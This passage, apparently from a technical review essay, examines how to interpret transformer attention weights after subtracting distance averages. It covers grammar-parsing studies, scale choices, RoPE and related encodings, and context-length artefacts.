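Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each figure comes from one training run. Allen-Zhu's later paper in the same series, Part 4.1 (2025), acknowledges that randomness can affect results on hard synthetic tasks. On one arithmetic task, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones even when two random seeds and four learning rates were tried.

Content mattered more when the tokens were ambiguous. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each of the three tokens in cfg3i with a word drawn at random from that token's set. The sets overlapped and came from a vocabulary of 90 words. With words drawn evenly from each set, 97.8% of the strings that the relative model generated from scratch were grammatical, compared with 90.1% for the distance-only model and 72.7% for the model with absolute position vectors. With a vocabulary of 300 words, all three models reached 100%. Allen-Zhu and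 Li also note that the position-only models do much worse than ordinary ones on natural text, so their success here depends partly on these grammars.

The 2025 journal version of Allen-Zhu and Li's paper calls uniform attention "surprisingly effective" and presents it as the motivation for Canon layers, the subject of Part 4.1. A Canon layer computes a learned combination of each token's vector and the three before it, then adds the result to that token's vector. Allen-Zhu found that Canon layers improved several skills, including learning grammars, and that even fixed random weights helped.

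Theoretical work also gives reason to expect position-only attention to be effective. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved that transformers with such attention can predict which tokens may come next in a restricted class of grammars. Their construction has one attention head in each layer for every possible tree shape. Each head collects the parts of a phrase from the positions where its tree shape would put them, and the feedforward network looks up which symbol they form.

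The proof requires all rules for a given symbol to have the same length, which is not true of the grammars in Allen-Zhu and Li's study. The number of tree shapes can also become very large. Nandakumar and colleagues say their construction mirrors the attention to phrase boundaries in trained models. But its attention weights are identical for every text, so it also shows that parsing is possible without attention that responds to content.

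### The case for a parsing algorithm

Allen-Zhu and Li interpret attention between phrase endings as a sign that the models carry out something like dynamic programming. This is a general method for solving a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones, and it is the standard way to parse ambiguous grammars. For parsing, let F(k, j, a) be true if the tokens from k + 1 to j can form a phrase of type a. If the grammar has a rule a → b c, then

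F(k, j, a) is true if F(k, i, b) and F(i, j, c) are both true for some position i between k and j

In the toy string, tokens 1–2 can form a C and tokens 3–5 can form a D, so tokens 1–5 can form an A by the rule A → C D. If the model stores information about each phrase at the phrase's last token, it has to move information from position 2 to position 5 to apply this rule. Positions 2 and 5 are adjacent phrase endings at level 3.

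Generating text requires a similar calculation of which symbols can come next. Suppose the symbol b can follow the first i tokens, tokens i + 1 to j form a c, and the grammar has a rule b → c a. Then the symbol a can follow the first j tokens. In the toy string, B can follow the first five tokens, tokens 6–8 form a D, and the grammar has the rule B → D C, so the next phrase can be a C. This step needs information from position 5 at position 8, and these two phrase endings have different top levels. The algorithm therefore predicts attention to adjacent phrase endings both at the same level and across levels, the pattern that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

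The separate evidence for storage comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's hidden states. Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the final layer to predict which symbol each token descends from at each level. The models never saw these symbols during training. The table gives the probes' accuracy on cfg3f, in percent, with an untrained model as a baseline.

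| Level | Absolute | Relative | Rotary | Distance-only | Uniform | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (smallest phrases) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 59.1 |
| 2 (largest phrases) | 85.9 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

These probes combined hidden states from the whole string. At phrase endings, probes that used only the hidden state at that position, or at most its immediate neighbours as well, were also accurate. This supports the idea that the model stores information about a phrase where the phrase ends.

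But the probes worked just as well on the position-only models, which gather information with fixed attention weights and do the remaining computation in their feedforward networks. So a model can represent phrase structure without attending specifically to phrase endings, and accurate probes do not imply that the full models build their representations through such attention. The probe and attention results are both compatible with dynamic programming, but they support each other less than they appear to.

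Algorithms other than dynamic programming would also use adjacent phrase endings. For example, a parser that keeps a stack of completed phrases, and joins the most recent ones whenever a rule fits, would need information from them. Dynamic programming differs in that it also keeps track of candidate phrases that are possible locally but are not part of the final tree. Allen-Zhu and Li labelled pairs according to the true tree, so their averages do not test whether the models attend to the endings of these false candidates. The models' success on ambiguous grammars is some evidence that they keep several possibilities open, but it comes from their output and not from the residuals.

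Allen-Zhu and Li point out that there are exponentially many ways to implement the algorithm and that identifying the one a model uses is nearly impossible. They claim only to have found elements that any implementation would share. Whether a model relies on the attention in question is a separate question, and answering it requires interventions like those in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, which Sharma, Dawes and Raval carried out on models trained on nested brackets.

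Other studies, mostly using different methods, also support the idea that transformers learn to parse. Zhao et al. (2023) showed that BERT-like models of moderate size can approximately execute the inside-outside algorithm, a form of dynamic programming that computes the probabilities of phrases, on a grammar of English. Probes recovered some of these probabilities from trained models. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models did worse on their own grammars. Probes of DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, identified the largest phrases in cfg3f with only 77.5% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that filling in a missing word usually requires only the nearby text. The results need not conflict, because the English grammar used by Zhao et al. produced strings of only 28 tokens on average.

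Garnier-Brun et al. (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, used attention maps as well as probes. They varied the number of levels of structure in their artificial data and compared the attention maps of models trained on different versions. The maps were consistent with an exact inference algorithm that combines information over longer and longer stretches of text. Because this approach changes the data instead of subtracting a baseline, it doesn't assume that positional attention depends only on distance, but it requires training a new model for each version.

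*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (2026) found a similar progression with probes. Early layers contained information about local patterns, and later layers combined it into a summary for predicting the next token. The order in which models learn a grammar is less clear. Allen-Zhu and Li found that probe accuracy rose fastest for the smallest phrases, whereas *Unraveling Syntax* reports that small transformers learn the parts of a grammar in parallel. These findings are compatible if all levels improve at the same time but at different speeds, which is roughly what Allen-Zhu and Li's probes show.

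*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up. Parley trained GPT-2-style models to predict the last token of strings from a smaller grammar, with three layers of rules and 1,872 possible tree shapes. The loss fell in stages. In the first, the models used only the two preceding tokens. Information about another phrase appeared with each later stage, starting with two three-token phrases near the end of the string, one after the other, and then a nine-token phrase. In models with 6 and 12 layers, probes could identify the largest phrases from about the middle layer onward, and the second half of the network gradually improved the prediction. This matches the two passes of the inside-outside algorithm, which first builds candidate phrases from the tokens and then uses the surrounding context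 to choose between them.

Models trained on strings with a single tree shape organised the computation differently, with each layer adding one level of the grammar. Three layers were enough for these models, but when the shapes varied, Parley could not get a three-layer model to reach the best possible loss, even after about ten million training steps.

The contrast matters for the residual because if every string has the same tree shape, phrases always end at the same positions. A head could attend to those positions in every text, and its residuals on phrase endings could be positive because the distance average also includes pairs elsewhere in the string. Those residuals would reflect position alone. In Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, rules of different lengths move the phrase endings from string to string, so attention to fixed positions could not follow them.

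## What the subtraction assumes, and when to use ratios or logarithms

Subtracting the distance average guarantees that the residuals average zero at every distance in the pool. The same would be true of any numbers that someone sorted into groups and centred. Allen-Zhu and Li treat the step as removing positional bias, and it is natural to read what remains as the head's response to content. That reading needs an assumption the arithmetic does not supply, namely that each weight is the sum of a part that depends only on distance and a part that depends only on content:

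A(j,i) = a(p) + C(j,i)

Attention weights cannot, in general, differ from the average by the same amount at every distance. If some kind of token received 0.01 less weight than average at every distance, its weight would be negative wherever the average is below 0.01. In the GPT-2 averages that Dangal and Shakya measured, the average is already below 0.01 at 20 tokens back.

### Content multiplies the effect of distance

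It is more plausible that content and distance add up in the attention score, before the softmax. Write c(j,i) for the content term and g(p) for the distance term:

s(j,i) = c(j,i) + g(p)

After the softmax, the weight is

A(j,i) = exp c(j,i) · exp g(p) / Z(j)

where Z(j) is the sum of exp[c(j,k) + g(j − k)] over all keys k from 1 to j. Content and distance now multiply each other. A property that makes a key more attractive adds a lot of weight where the distance term is high and very little where it is low.

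Raising a key's content term by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles its odds, meaning its weight divided by the combined weight of all the other keys. This changes its weight from A to 2A/(1 + A), so a nearby key rises from 0.20 to 0.333, while a distant key rises only from 0.002 to 0.004. If both keys started at the average for their distance, their residuals are now +0.133 and +0.002. Before rounding, the first residual is about 67 times the second, although both content terms rose by the same amount.

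The table shows the same two changes on five scales, with the starting weights as baselines. The last row uses an assumed standard deviation of half the average weight at each distance.

| Scale | Near key (0.20 → 0.333) | Far key (0.002 → 0.004) | Effect of near-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +0.133 | +0.002 | almost none |
| Ratio | 1.67 | 2.00 | unstable when the baseline is tiny |
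| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.51 | 0.69 | can dominate an average |
| Change in log-odds | 0.69 | 0.69 | can dominate an average |
| Standardised score | 1.33 | 1.99 | inflated when the weights hardly vary |

Only the log-odds give exactly the same result for both keys. The ratio for the near key is less than 2 because the key's own gain increases the total that the softmax divides by. This hardly matters for small weights, where ratios, logarithms and log-odds carry the same information, but they differ for heads that put nearly all their attention on one token. When a weight rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the difference is 0.009 and the ratio is 1.009, but the log-odds increase by 2.3 because the attention left for all the other keys has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

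Standardised scores divide the residual by the standard deviation at that distance, so they depend on how spread out the other weights are. An average of 0.002 could come from weights that are all close to 0.002, or from a head that gives 0.2 to one key in a hundred and nothing to the rest. In the second case the standard deviation is 0.02, and the far key's rise would score 0.10 instead of 1.99. A standardised score measures how unusual a weight is among pairs at the same distance, not how strongly the head prefers the key.

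### What happens to near-zero weights

Most weights at long distances are close to zero, so choosing a scale largely means deciding how much these weights should count. They count heavily on a logarithmic scale. A fall from 0.000001 to 0.00000001 changes the natural logarithm by 4.6, as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.005, even though the first fall barely changes the head's output.

Weights much below 0.00000006 also cause a problem, because standard 16-bit floating point rounds them to zero, which has no finite logarithm. Computing the logarithm directly from the scores, as s(j,i) − log Z(j), avoids this. Adding a small constant to every weight also avoids it, but distorts the ratios between weights. With a constant of 0.0001, the ratio of 0.00004 to 0.00002 becomes 1.17 instead of 2.

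An analysis that uses log weights should subtract the mean of the logarithms at each distance rather than the logarithm of M(p), which is always at least as high and often far higher. Suppose one key in a hundred receives a weight of 0.2 and the others receive 0.0001. The average weight is 0.0021, so an ordinary key has only 5% of the average and seems to receive unusually little attention. The mean logarithm corresponds to a weight of 0.00011, which is close to the ordinary key's weight.

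With logarithms, unlike plain residuals, it also matters whether you average over heads first or last. If one head gives a key a weight of 0.5 and another gives it 0.0005, the logarithm of the mean weight is −1.4, but the mean of the logarithms is −4.1. Xiang averages the weights over all layers and heads before taking the logarithm, so the heads with the largest weights determine the result.

Vig and Belinkov considered using variance to measure how much a head's weights depend on content. They decided against it because, once they had excluded attention to the first token, many content-sensitive heads had weights near zero almost everywhere, and therefore very low variance. They used absolute deviations instead, divided by the head's total remaining weight. Low variance is a bigger problem for a standardised score, which divides by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.0001,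 a weight only 0.0005 above its average gets a score of 5. Setting a minimum standard deviation prevents this, but the minimum is another arbitrary choice.

### Keys compete for the same attention

Because of the division by Z(j), a key's weight can change even when its own score does not. Suppose one key matches the query so well that its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.60. The total weight of the other keys then falls from 0.80 to 0.40, so each of them loses half its weight. An unrelated key that used to receive the average of 0.05 now receives 0.025. Its residual of −0.025 comes from the other key's better match and does not mean that the head scores this key lower than before.

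This affects how to read Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison of phrase endings with their neighbours. If a phrase ending attracts attention, the tokens beside it lose some, so a negative residual next to a phrase ending is not evidence that the head avoids that position. The difference between the two residuals also slightly overstates the preference for phrase endings. For example, when a phrase ending's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.333, a neighbour's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.083. The two changes differ by 0.15, and the neighbour's drop accounts for about a ninth of that difference.

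Attention sinks reduce the weight on other keys in the same way, often by a larger amount. A head might give the first token 90% of its attention when nothing else is relevant and 50% otherwise. The remaining keys then share 10% in one case and 50% in the other, and this fivefold difference affects all their residuals. Excluding the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 removes this variation, but the remaining keys still compete with each other.

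Logarithms make the competition easier to handle, because every key of the same query loses or gains the same amount. In the example, halving lowers the logarithm by 0.69 whether the key had 0.05 or 0.002 before. The shared amount cancels in a comparison between two keys of one query:

log A(j,i) − log A(j,k) = s(j,i) − s(j,k)

Comparisons between different queries don't have this advantage. With the additive score model, subtracting the mean log weight at distance p gives

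[c(j,i) − mean c at distance p] − [log Z(j) − mean log Z at distance p]

The distance term g(p) cancels completely, as the logarithm was meant to ensure. The first bracket gives the content term only relative to its average at that distance, which would be true on any scale. The second bracket is the competition, which also varies with context length.

### Content that is typical of a distance

Some kinds of content are much more common at some distances than at others. In Vig and Belinkov's Wikipedia sentences, neighbouring tokens had a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, compared with 7% for tokens at distance 5 and 2% at distance 10. Of all the relations, 99.8% spanned 18 tokens or fewer.

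Suppose a head ignores distance and gives 0.10 to every key grammatically related to the query and 0.02 to every other key. (The example leaves aside the requirement that each query's weights sum to 1.) With Vig and Belinkov's figures, the averages and residuals would be as follows.

| Distance | Share of related pairs | M(p) | Residual, related | Residual, unrelated | Ratio to M(p), related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
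| 1 | 0.42 | 0.0536 | +0.0464 | −0.0336 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0256 | +0.0744 | −0.0056 | 3.91 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.0216 | +0.0784 | −0.0016 | 4.63 |

The distance average falls by 60% between distances 1 and 10 entirely because of grammar, so subtracting it removes part of the head's response to grammar. Because the residuals of related pairs are scaled by 1 − f, the loss is greatest between neighbours, where the head's response to grammar wrongly appears weakest.

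Ratios make the distortion worse in this example, since they vary from 1.87 to 4.63. Log residuals of the related pairs would be 0.93, 1.50 and 1.58, shrunk at each distance by the same factor as the difference. Comparing related pairs directly with unrelated pairs at the same distance, as in Xiang's comparison of paragraphs, helps. It gives a difference of 0.08 and a ratio of 5 at all three distances. This works only for a property that someone has labelled. Any other content typical of a distance, such as the tendency of articles to stand just before nouns, stays in both groups.

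You can't tell from the distance averages alone how much of them is due to content. A purely positional head could have the same averages as the hypothetical grammar head. The two would differ in how much their weights vary around the average, since the positional head would give every pair at distance 1 the same weight, 0.0536. GPT-2's head 11 in layer 4 comes close to being purely positional, because it nearly always attends to the previous token. Subtraction correctly leaves almost all of its residuals near zero.

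In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged each head's attention by token identity rather than by distance. One such average might be how much "was" attends to "October" across a corpus. They then studied how far each head's output departed from what these averages predict. The departures included syntactic processing, learning from examples in the prompt, and positional computation. When they ranked heads by the size of the departure, some of the heads they found were positional.

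In both methods, the remainder contains whatever the average did not take into account. Averaging by distance leaves in the effects of token identity, and averaging by identity leaves in the effects of distance. Computing a separate average for every combination of distance and token pair would require far more text. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion ordered pairs at each distance, and most of them would never occur.

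### Whether scores split into content and distance

So far, we have assumed that the score is a content term plus a distance term. This means that if moving one key from distance 5 to distance 15 lowers its score by 1, then moving any other key between the same two distances must also lower its score by 1, whatever the query.

Additive distance biases, such as ALiBi and the encoding in T5, meet this requirement exactly within a layer. T5, a 2019 Google model, adds a learned amount for each distance. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes such encodings as the softmax of the sum of two independent matrices, one for content and one for distance. Beyond the first layer, the content term may also reflect token positions, because the hidden states carry traces of them.

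Independence limits what such a head can do. Suppose relevant keys have a content term of C, irrelevant ones have zero, and the bias subtracts m for each token of distance. The head then attends most to the nearest relevant key only if that key is less than C/m tokens further away than the nearest irrelevant one. With C = 10 and m = 0.1, an irrelevant key more than 100 tokens closer than the nearest relevant key gets more attention.

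Opper and colleagues designed an attention mechanism without this limit. It first discards keys whose content score is too low and then measures distance by counting only the keys that remain. They tested it on a task that requires recalling the most recent value written to memory and ignoring everything after it. When the irrelevant stretches were much longer than in training, a small model with learned distance biases solved 70% of the test strings, and the new mechanism solved all of them. In the attention to the nearest phrase ending that Allen-Zhu and Li report, content also determines which keys qualify, and position chooses among them. A baseline that depends on token distance alone cannot describe this choice, because the nearest qualifying key may be 3 tokens back in one text and 80 in another.

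Learned absolute position vectors allow some interaction between content and position through the two cross-terms that multiply one token's content with the other's position. *Deconstructing Positional Information* tested whether such interaction matters by training six-layer models to report how far apart two trigger words were in a random sequence. Models with RoPE learned fastest and were the most accurate, followed by those with absolute position vectors. Models with ALiBi did poorly, and those with T5-style biases failed to learn the task.

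RoPE, which has no separate distance term, goes further. It splits the query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. In plane f, let a and b be the lengths of the query's and key's arrows, φ the angle between them before rotation, and ω the angle by which RoPE rotates them per token. Leaving out the constant 1/√d, the score is

s(j,i) = Σ a_f b_f cos(ω_f p + φ_f)

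where the sum runs over all planes. The distance p appears only inside the cosine. The lengths a and b, which come from the two tokens, determine how strongly distance affects the score, and the angle φ, which also comes from the tokens, determines which distance gives the highest score.

As an example of how this affects an average, suppose there is a single plane, the product of the lengths is 2, the rotation is 0.1 radians per token, and two pairs of tokens have φ = −0.5 and φ = −1.5.

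| | Score at distance 5 | Score at distance 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with φ = −0.5 | 2.00 | 1.08 |
| Pair with φ = −1.5 | 1.08 | 2.00 |
| Average | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Moving the key from distance 5 to distance 15 lowers the first score by 0.92, which divides the odds by 2.5, and raises the second score by the same amount, which multiplies the odds by 2.5. Because the average score is the same at both distances, subtracting it would leave the whole effect of distance in the residuals. *LLM Biases* (2026) similarly concludes from the formula that two identical keys at different distances can have different scores, but that without further assumptions the difference need not favour either recent or early tokens.

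In *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) regard this entanglement as a defect. Their alternative, PoPE, removes the angle φ, so that tokens can no longer shift the preferred distance. They tested both encodings on a task where the model must find a given character in a string and then report the character a given number of places to its left or right. Accuracy averaged 11% with RoPE and 95% with PoPE. This result is compatible with RoPE's success at judging the distance between trigger words, because any link between content and distance helps on that task, while the string task requires the model to combine an arbitrary character with an arbitrary offset.

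The gap was small on ordinary text. For models with 124 million parameters, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.33 with PoPE and 21.55 with RoPE. PoPE does not make scores additive either, because the lengths still multiply the cosines. Content therefore still determines how much distance matters, and a single curve for all pairs is still an approximation.

*Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) splits the RoPE score into two parts. The first, which the paper calls the intrinsic distance bias, is the mean score over the tokens that might occupy two positions, and it closely parallels the average at each distance. The second is the remainder, which averages zero by construction but still contains a cosine and a sine of the distance in every rotation plane, multiplied by how much the two tokens differ from the mean. Subtracting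 the average would leave these terms in the score, even if the average were estimated perfectly.

The replacement encoding that Wang and colleagues propose is an extreme case. It multiplies the content score by a cosine whose frequency depends on both tokens. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the mean score approaches zero as distance grows while the variance stays above a fixed positive level. A researcher who averaged the scores at long distances in such a model would find almost no positional effect, even though every score depends on distance.

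### How good the approximation is in trained models

RoPE allows content and distance to interact strongly, but in trained heads the interaction may be weak. *TriAttention* (2026) found that in most heads, the queries point in nearly the same direction as each other before rotation, and so do the keys. If a head's queries were all identical, and its keys were too, the lengths and angles in the formula would be constants and the score would depend only on distance. The paper therefore computed a distance curve for each head from its mean query and mean key, and compared it with the actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The average correlation across heads was above 0.5 in models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and the most common values were between 0.6 and 0.9.

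For a typical head, then, a single curve captures only part of how scores vary with distance, since a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half of the variance. The vectors also vary more than their tight clustering suggests. About 90% of the heads in Qwen3-8B scored above 0.95 on a measure that equals 1 when all vectors point the same way. At a value of 0.95, vectors of equal length can still typically deviate from their mean by about 31% of their length, and the softmax then magnifies differences in the attention scores.

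Heads also differ in how much RoPE can affect them. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) writes the score as its value without rotation plus a correction for distance. The correction contains both token vectors, so this doesn't separate content from distance either. But we can calculate the size of the correction relative to the unrotated part, which Bento calls ρ, from the learned matrices without running the model. If ρ is zero, the score of a given query and key is the same at all the distances tested.

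Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head, a type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what came next. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74 in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ. When the distance average for such a head falls steeply, RoPE probably contributes little to the fall. The fall more likely reflects how far apart repeated tokens usually are, or positional traces in the hidden states, and subtracting the average may remove some of the matching that makes the head interesting. A high ρ is harder to interpret, because it measures how much distance could affect a head, not how much it does on real text.

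The opposite problem arises in heads that respond to position but choose the distance according to the query. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define a head as positional on a given input if rearranging the keys leaves the scores at each position unchanged, and as symbolic if the scores move with the keys. They prove that a head can be both only if it spreads its attention evenly. The definition considers one query at a time, so a positional head may still attend 2 tokens back from one query and 6 back from another.

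In a follow-up paper, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) found heads that do this. They trained a 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer on sequences in which a number gives the distance to the next item to read. Some heads learned to use the number as an offset, so a query containing "2" attended mainly to the token two positions back.

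Suppose such a head gives all its attention to the indicated token, and the numbers 1 to 4 are equally common among the queries. The average is then 0.25 at each of the four distances, so the indicated token has a residual of +0.75 and the tokens at the other three distances have −0.25. These large residuals reflect only the content of the query, because the head would attend to the same position whatever token stood there. Computing a separate distance average for each number would reduce all the residuals to zero. Using ratios or logarithms would not remove the effect, because the baseline is wrong for every query.

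### Choosing a scale

Differences are the right choice for measuring how much information a head moves. The head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a residual of +0.05 means that a value vector gets 0.05 more weight than is usual at that distance. A doubling from 0.0001 to 0.0002 has almost no effect on the output, and the difference is correspondingly small. The drawback is that an average of differences over many distances mostly reflects the distances where weights are high.

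Division is better than subtraction for testing whether a preference is equally strong at different distances. The most stable ratio divides the mean weight of the labelled pairs at one distance by the mean weight of a comparison group at the same distance. Averaging the ratios of individual pairs is riskier, since a few pairs with tiny baselines can dominate the result. If the preference for the nearest phrase ending that Allen-Zhu and Li report also appeared in ratios of mean weights, the general decline of weights with distance could no longer explain it.

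Logarithms suit questions about the scores themselves, such as whether a property adds the same amount to the score at every distance, or which of two keys scores higher for a query. They work best for comparing keys within a single query, because the softmax denominator is the same for each key and cancels. For a head that often gives one key most of its attention, log-odds better measure the change in that key's score, provided the other scores in the row stay the same.

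The difference in mean weight and the difference in mean logarithm can have opposite signs. Suppose ten labelled pairs at one distance have one weight of 0.5 and nine of 0.001, while every comparison pair has a weight of 0.01. The labelled pairs have a mean weight of 0.051, about five times that of the comparison pairs. Their mean logarithm corresponds to a weight of 0.0019, about a fifth of the comparison value. Both results are correct, because the labelled pairs receive more attention on average, but most of them receive less than a comparison pair. Plotting the two sets of weights would show this.

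Standardised scores are mainly useful for finding unusual pairs across heads whose weights vary by very different amounts. The original weights can then show whether those pairs matter. Standardised scores are a poor measure of how strong a preference is, because a head that responds strongly to a common property has more variable weights, and the larger standard deviation lowers its scores.

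## Positional effects that survive the subtraction

The distance average is a single number for each distance, so any positional effect that differs between pairs at the same distance stays in the residual, where it can be mistaken for a response to content. Some of these effects come from attention itself, and others from the way researchers group token pairs. Choosing a better scale doesn't remove them, because the baseline itself is wrong.

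### Context length

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the available keys ignores content and has no preference for near tokens. The query at position j can attend to j keys, including itself, so each weight is 1/j. In a text of n tokens, every query from p + 1 to n has one key at distance p, and the distance average is

M(p) = [1/(p + 1) + 1/(p + 2) + … + 1/n] / (n − p)

With four tokens, the average weight at distance 1 is M(1) = (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.361. Query 2 gives key 1 a weight of 0.5, so the residual is +0.139. Query 4 gives key 3 a weight of 0.25, so the residual is −0.111. Both pairs are neighbouring tokens, and the head weights all available keys equally, but query 4 has twice as many keys as query 2, so each key gets half the weight. Residuals also fall from one query to the next at the other distances.

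| Query | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.479 | – | – | – |
| 2 | +0.139 | −0.021 | – | – |
| 3 | +0.042 | −0.028 | −0.188 | – |
| 4 | 0 | −0.042 | −0.111 | −0.271 |

The remaining positional effect becomes a problem when the labelled pairs tend to come earlier or later in a text than other pairs. For a uniform head and 512-token texts, M(10) is 0.0077, so residuals at distance 10 are positive up to query 129 and negative after that. Suppose all the labelled pairs at this distance have queries in the first half of the text, and all the comparison pairs have queries in the second half. Their mean weights would be 0.0130 and 0.0027, and this almost fivefold difference would look like an effect of the label. Many features, such as headings, definitions or the import statements in a program, do cluster in one part of a text. Ratios and logarithms don't remove the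 effect, since a uniform head's weight at query j is 1/j, and the logarithm of 1/j falls by 0.69 every time j doubles.

Heads that do care about distance have the same problem. If the scores depend only on distance, through a term g(p), the weight at distance p is

A(j,i) = exp g(p) / [exp g(0) + exp g(1) + … + exp g(j − 1)]

Each extra token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so the weight at a fixed distance always falls as the context grows. Singh, Mishra and Raut derived this decline in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) and measured it in one-layer, one-head models with rotary encoding. The models learned, on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, to copy the token one, two or three positions before the last. On sequences of up to 48 tokens, they still attended most to the correct distance, but less strongly. For the token three positions back, the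 fitted curve gives a weight of 0.90 with 12 tokens and 0.69 with 48. Subtracting one average for distance 3 would therefore leave positive residuals in short contexts and negative ones in long contexts, although the model applies the same rule in both.

The remaining positional effect is largest in heads that spread attention over many tokens. In a head whose exponentiated scores halve with each step back, the softmax denominator is almost constant after ten tokens, so the weight at each distance is too. In a uniform head, the denominator grows with every token, so the weight at each distance keeps falling to the end of the text.

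Xiang measured the size of the effect in a study of paragraph boundaries. Xiang trained models whose position encoding rotates separate groups of query and key coordinates for the paragraph, sentence and token numbers, so the paragraph number can affect attention independently of the other two. The models had eight layers of eight heads and 1,024-token windows, and training was repeated three times for each collection of texts. The collections were WikiText-2, OpenWebText web pages, and Python code, in which blocks separated by blank lines counted as paragraphs.

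Let Ā be the attention weight averaged over all 64 heads. Xiang fitted a straight line to its logarithm and kept the remainder D:

log Ā(j,i) = β₀ + β₁p + D(j,i)

The estimated effect of being k paragraphs apart is then

U(k) = Σ w(p) × [mean D of pairs k paragraphs apart − mean D of pairs in the same paragraph]

where both means are at exactly distance p, and w(p) is the share of the pairs k paragraphs apart that lie at that distance. Since both groups have the same distance, the straight line cancels out of the difference. It mattered only in Xiang's earlier version, which pooled distances.

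Xiang fitted a curve to U(k) for each collection. The curves' lowest values were −0.772 for Python, −0.481 for WikiText-2 and −0.305 for OpenWebText. At those points, the typical weight between paragraphs was 46%, 62% and 74% of the typical weight within a paragraph at the same distance.

Matching token pairs on distance does not control for context length. Among pairs in the same paragraph and 120 to 230 tokens apart, the mean log weight was −4.86 for queries at positions 62 to 125 and −6.37 for queries at positions 510 to 1,021, so the typical weight fell to 22% of its earlier value. For a head that attends uniformly, the mean log weight would fall from about −4.8 to about −6.6, so the growing context could account for the whole drop. The comparison is imperfect because a query at position 125 or earlier can attend 120 tokens back only to one of the first few tokens, where an attention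 sink may raise the weight.

The effect was large in an analysis of individual paragraphs. For each paragraph, Xiang averaged the log weights of the token pairs connecting it to its neighbours, relative to pairs within paragraphs. In a pilot run on part of WikiText-2, with the baseline matched only on distance, this value had a correlation of about −0.96 with the paragraph's position in the document. Xiang then also matched the baseline on query-position band, with each band covering about twice as many positions as the one before. This removed most of the correlation.

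After the subtraction, the values still fell from the start of a document to its end, by 0.48 in WikiText-2 and 0.35 in OpenWebText, compared with 0.04 in Python. In the two prose collections, this fall is at least as large as the estimated effect of paragraph boundaries. Xiang treats it as a leftover of the artefact, not as a finding. One likely reason is the width of the bands. The context can double in length within a single band, which changes a uniform head's log weight by 0.69.

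Xiang's main estimates compare pairs at the same distance but not in the same query band, so they may contain a little of the same artefact. A pair that crosses a paragraph boundary must have its query after the first paragraph, whereas a pair within a paragraph can come earlier. By a rough calculation, a uniform head would show a spurious difference of −0.07 between the two groups at distance 60 in a document of eight 122-token paragraphs, which is small compared with −0.481. The effect of context length is mostly hidden in averages over whole documents but appears when an analysis compares different parts of a document.

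The most direct fix is to compute a separate average M(p, b) for every distance p and query band b. If the last position in a band is r times the first, context length can change a uniform head's log weight by at most log r within the band, which is 0.18 for a band that spans 20%. But each average then uses fewer pairs. Even with the wide bands, Xiang had to limit the paragraph analysis to distances of up to 256 tokens, with between 848 and 959 usable combinations of distance and band in each collection.

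Another option is to multiply each weight by j before computing the averages. *BatchEval* (2024), which describes a method for scoring texts in batches with language models, does this to make its attention plots comparable across positions. The adjustment is exact for a uniform head, where every weight becomes 1, but it overcorrects a local head. In the halving head, the weight one step back is about 0.25 for all but the first few queries. Multiplying by j turns this into 2.5 at query 10 and 125 at query 500, which is a far larger dependence on position than the adjustment was meant to remove.

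A third approach is to rescale the averages for each query so that they sum to 1, as Adler and colleagues do with their averages by token identity. The baseline for a pair becomes M(p) / [M(0) + … + M(j − 1)]. In the four-token example, this shrinks the residual of query 2 on key 1 from +0.139 to +0.091, and that of query 4 on key 3 from −0.111 to −0.004, but it moves the residual of query 4 on key 1 from 0 to +0.074. Rescaling corrects the total for each query but not the relative sizes of the averages, which still mix short contexts with long ones.

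### Attention sinks

An attention sink distorts the averages most at long distances, where each average covers few pairs. In a 512-token text, only 12 pairs are 500 tokens apart, so a sink weight of 0.7 adds 0.7/12 = 0.058 to the average.

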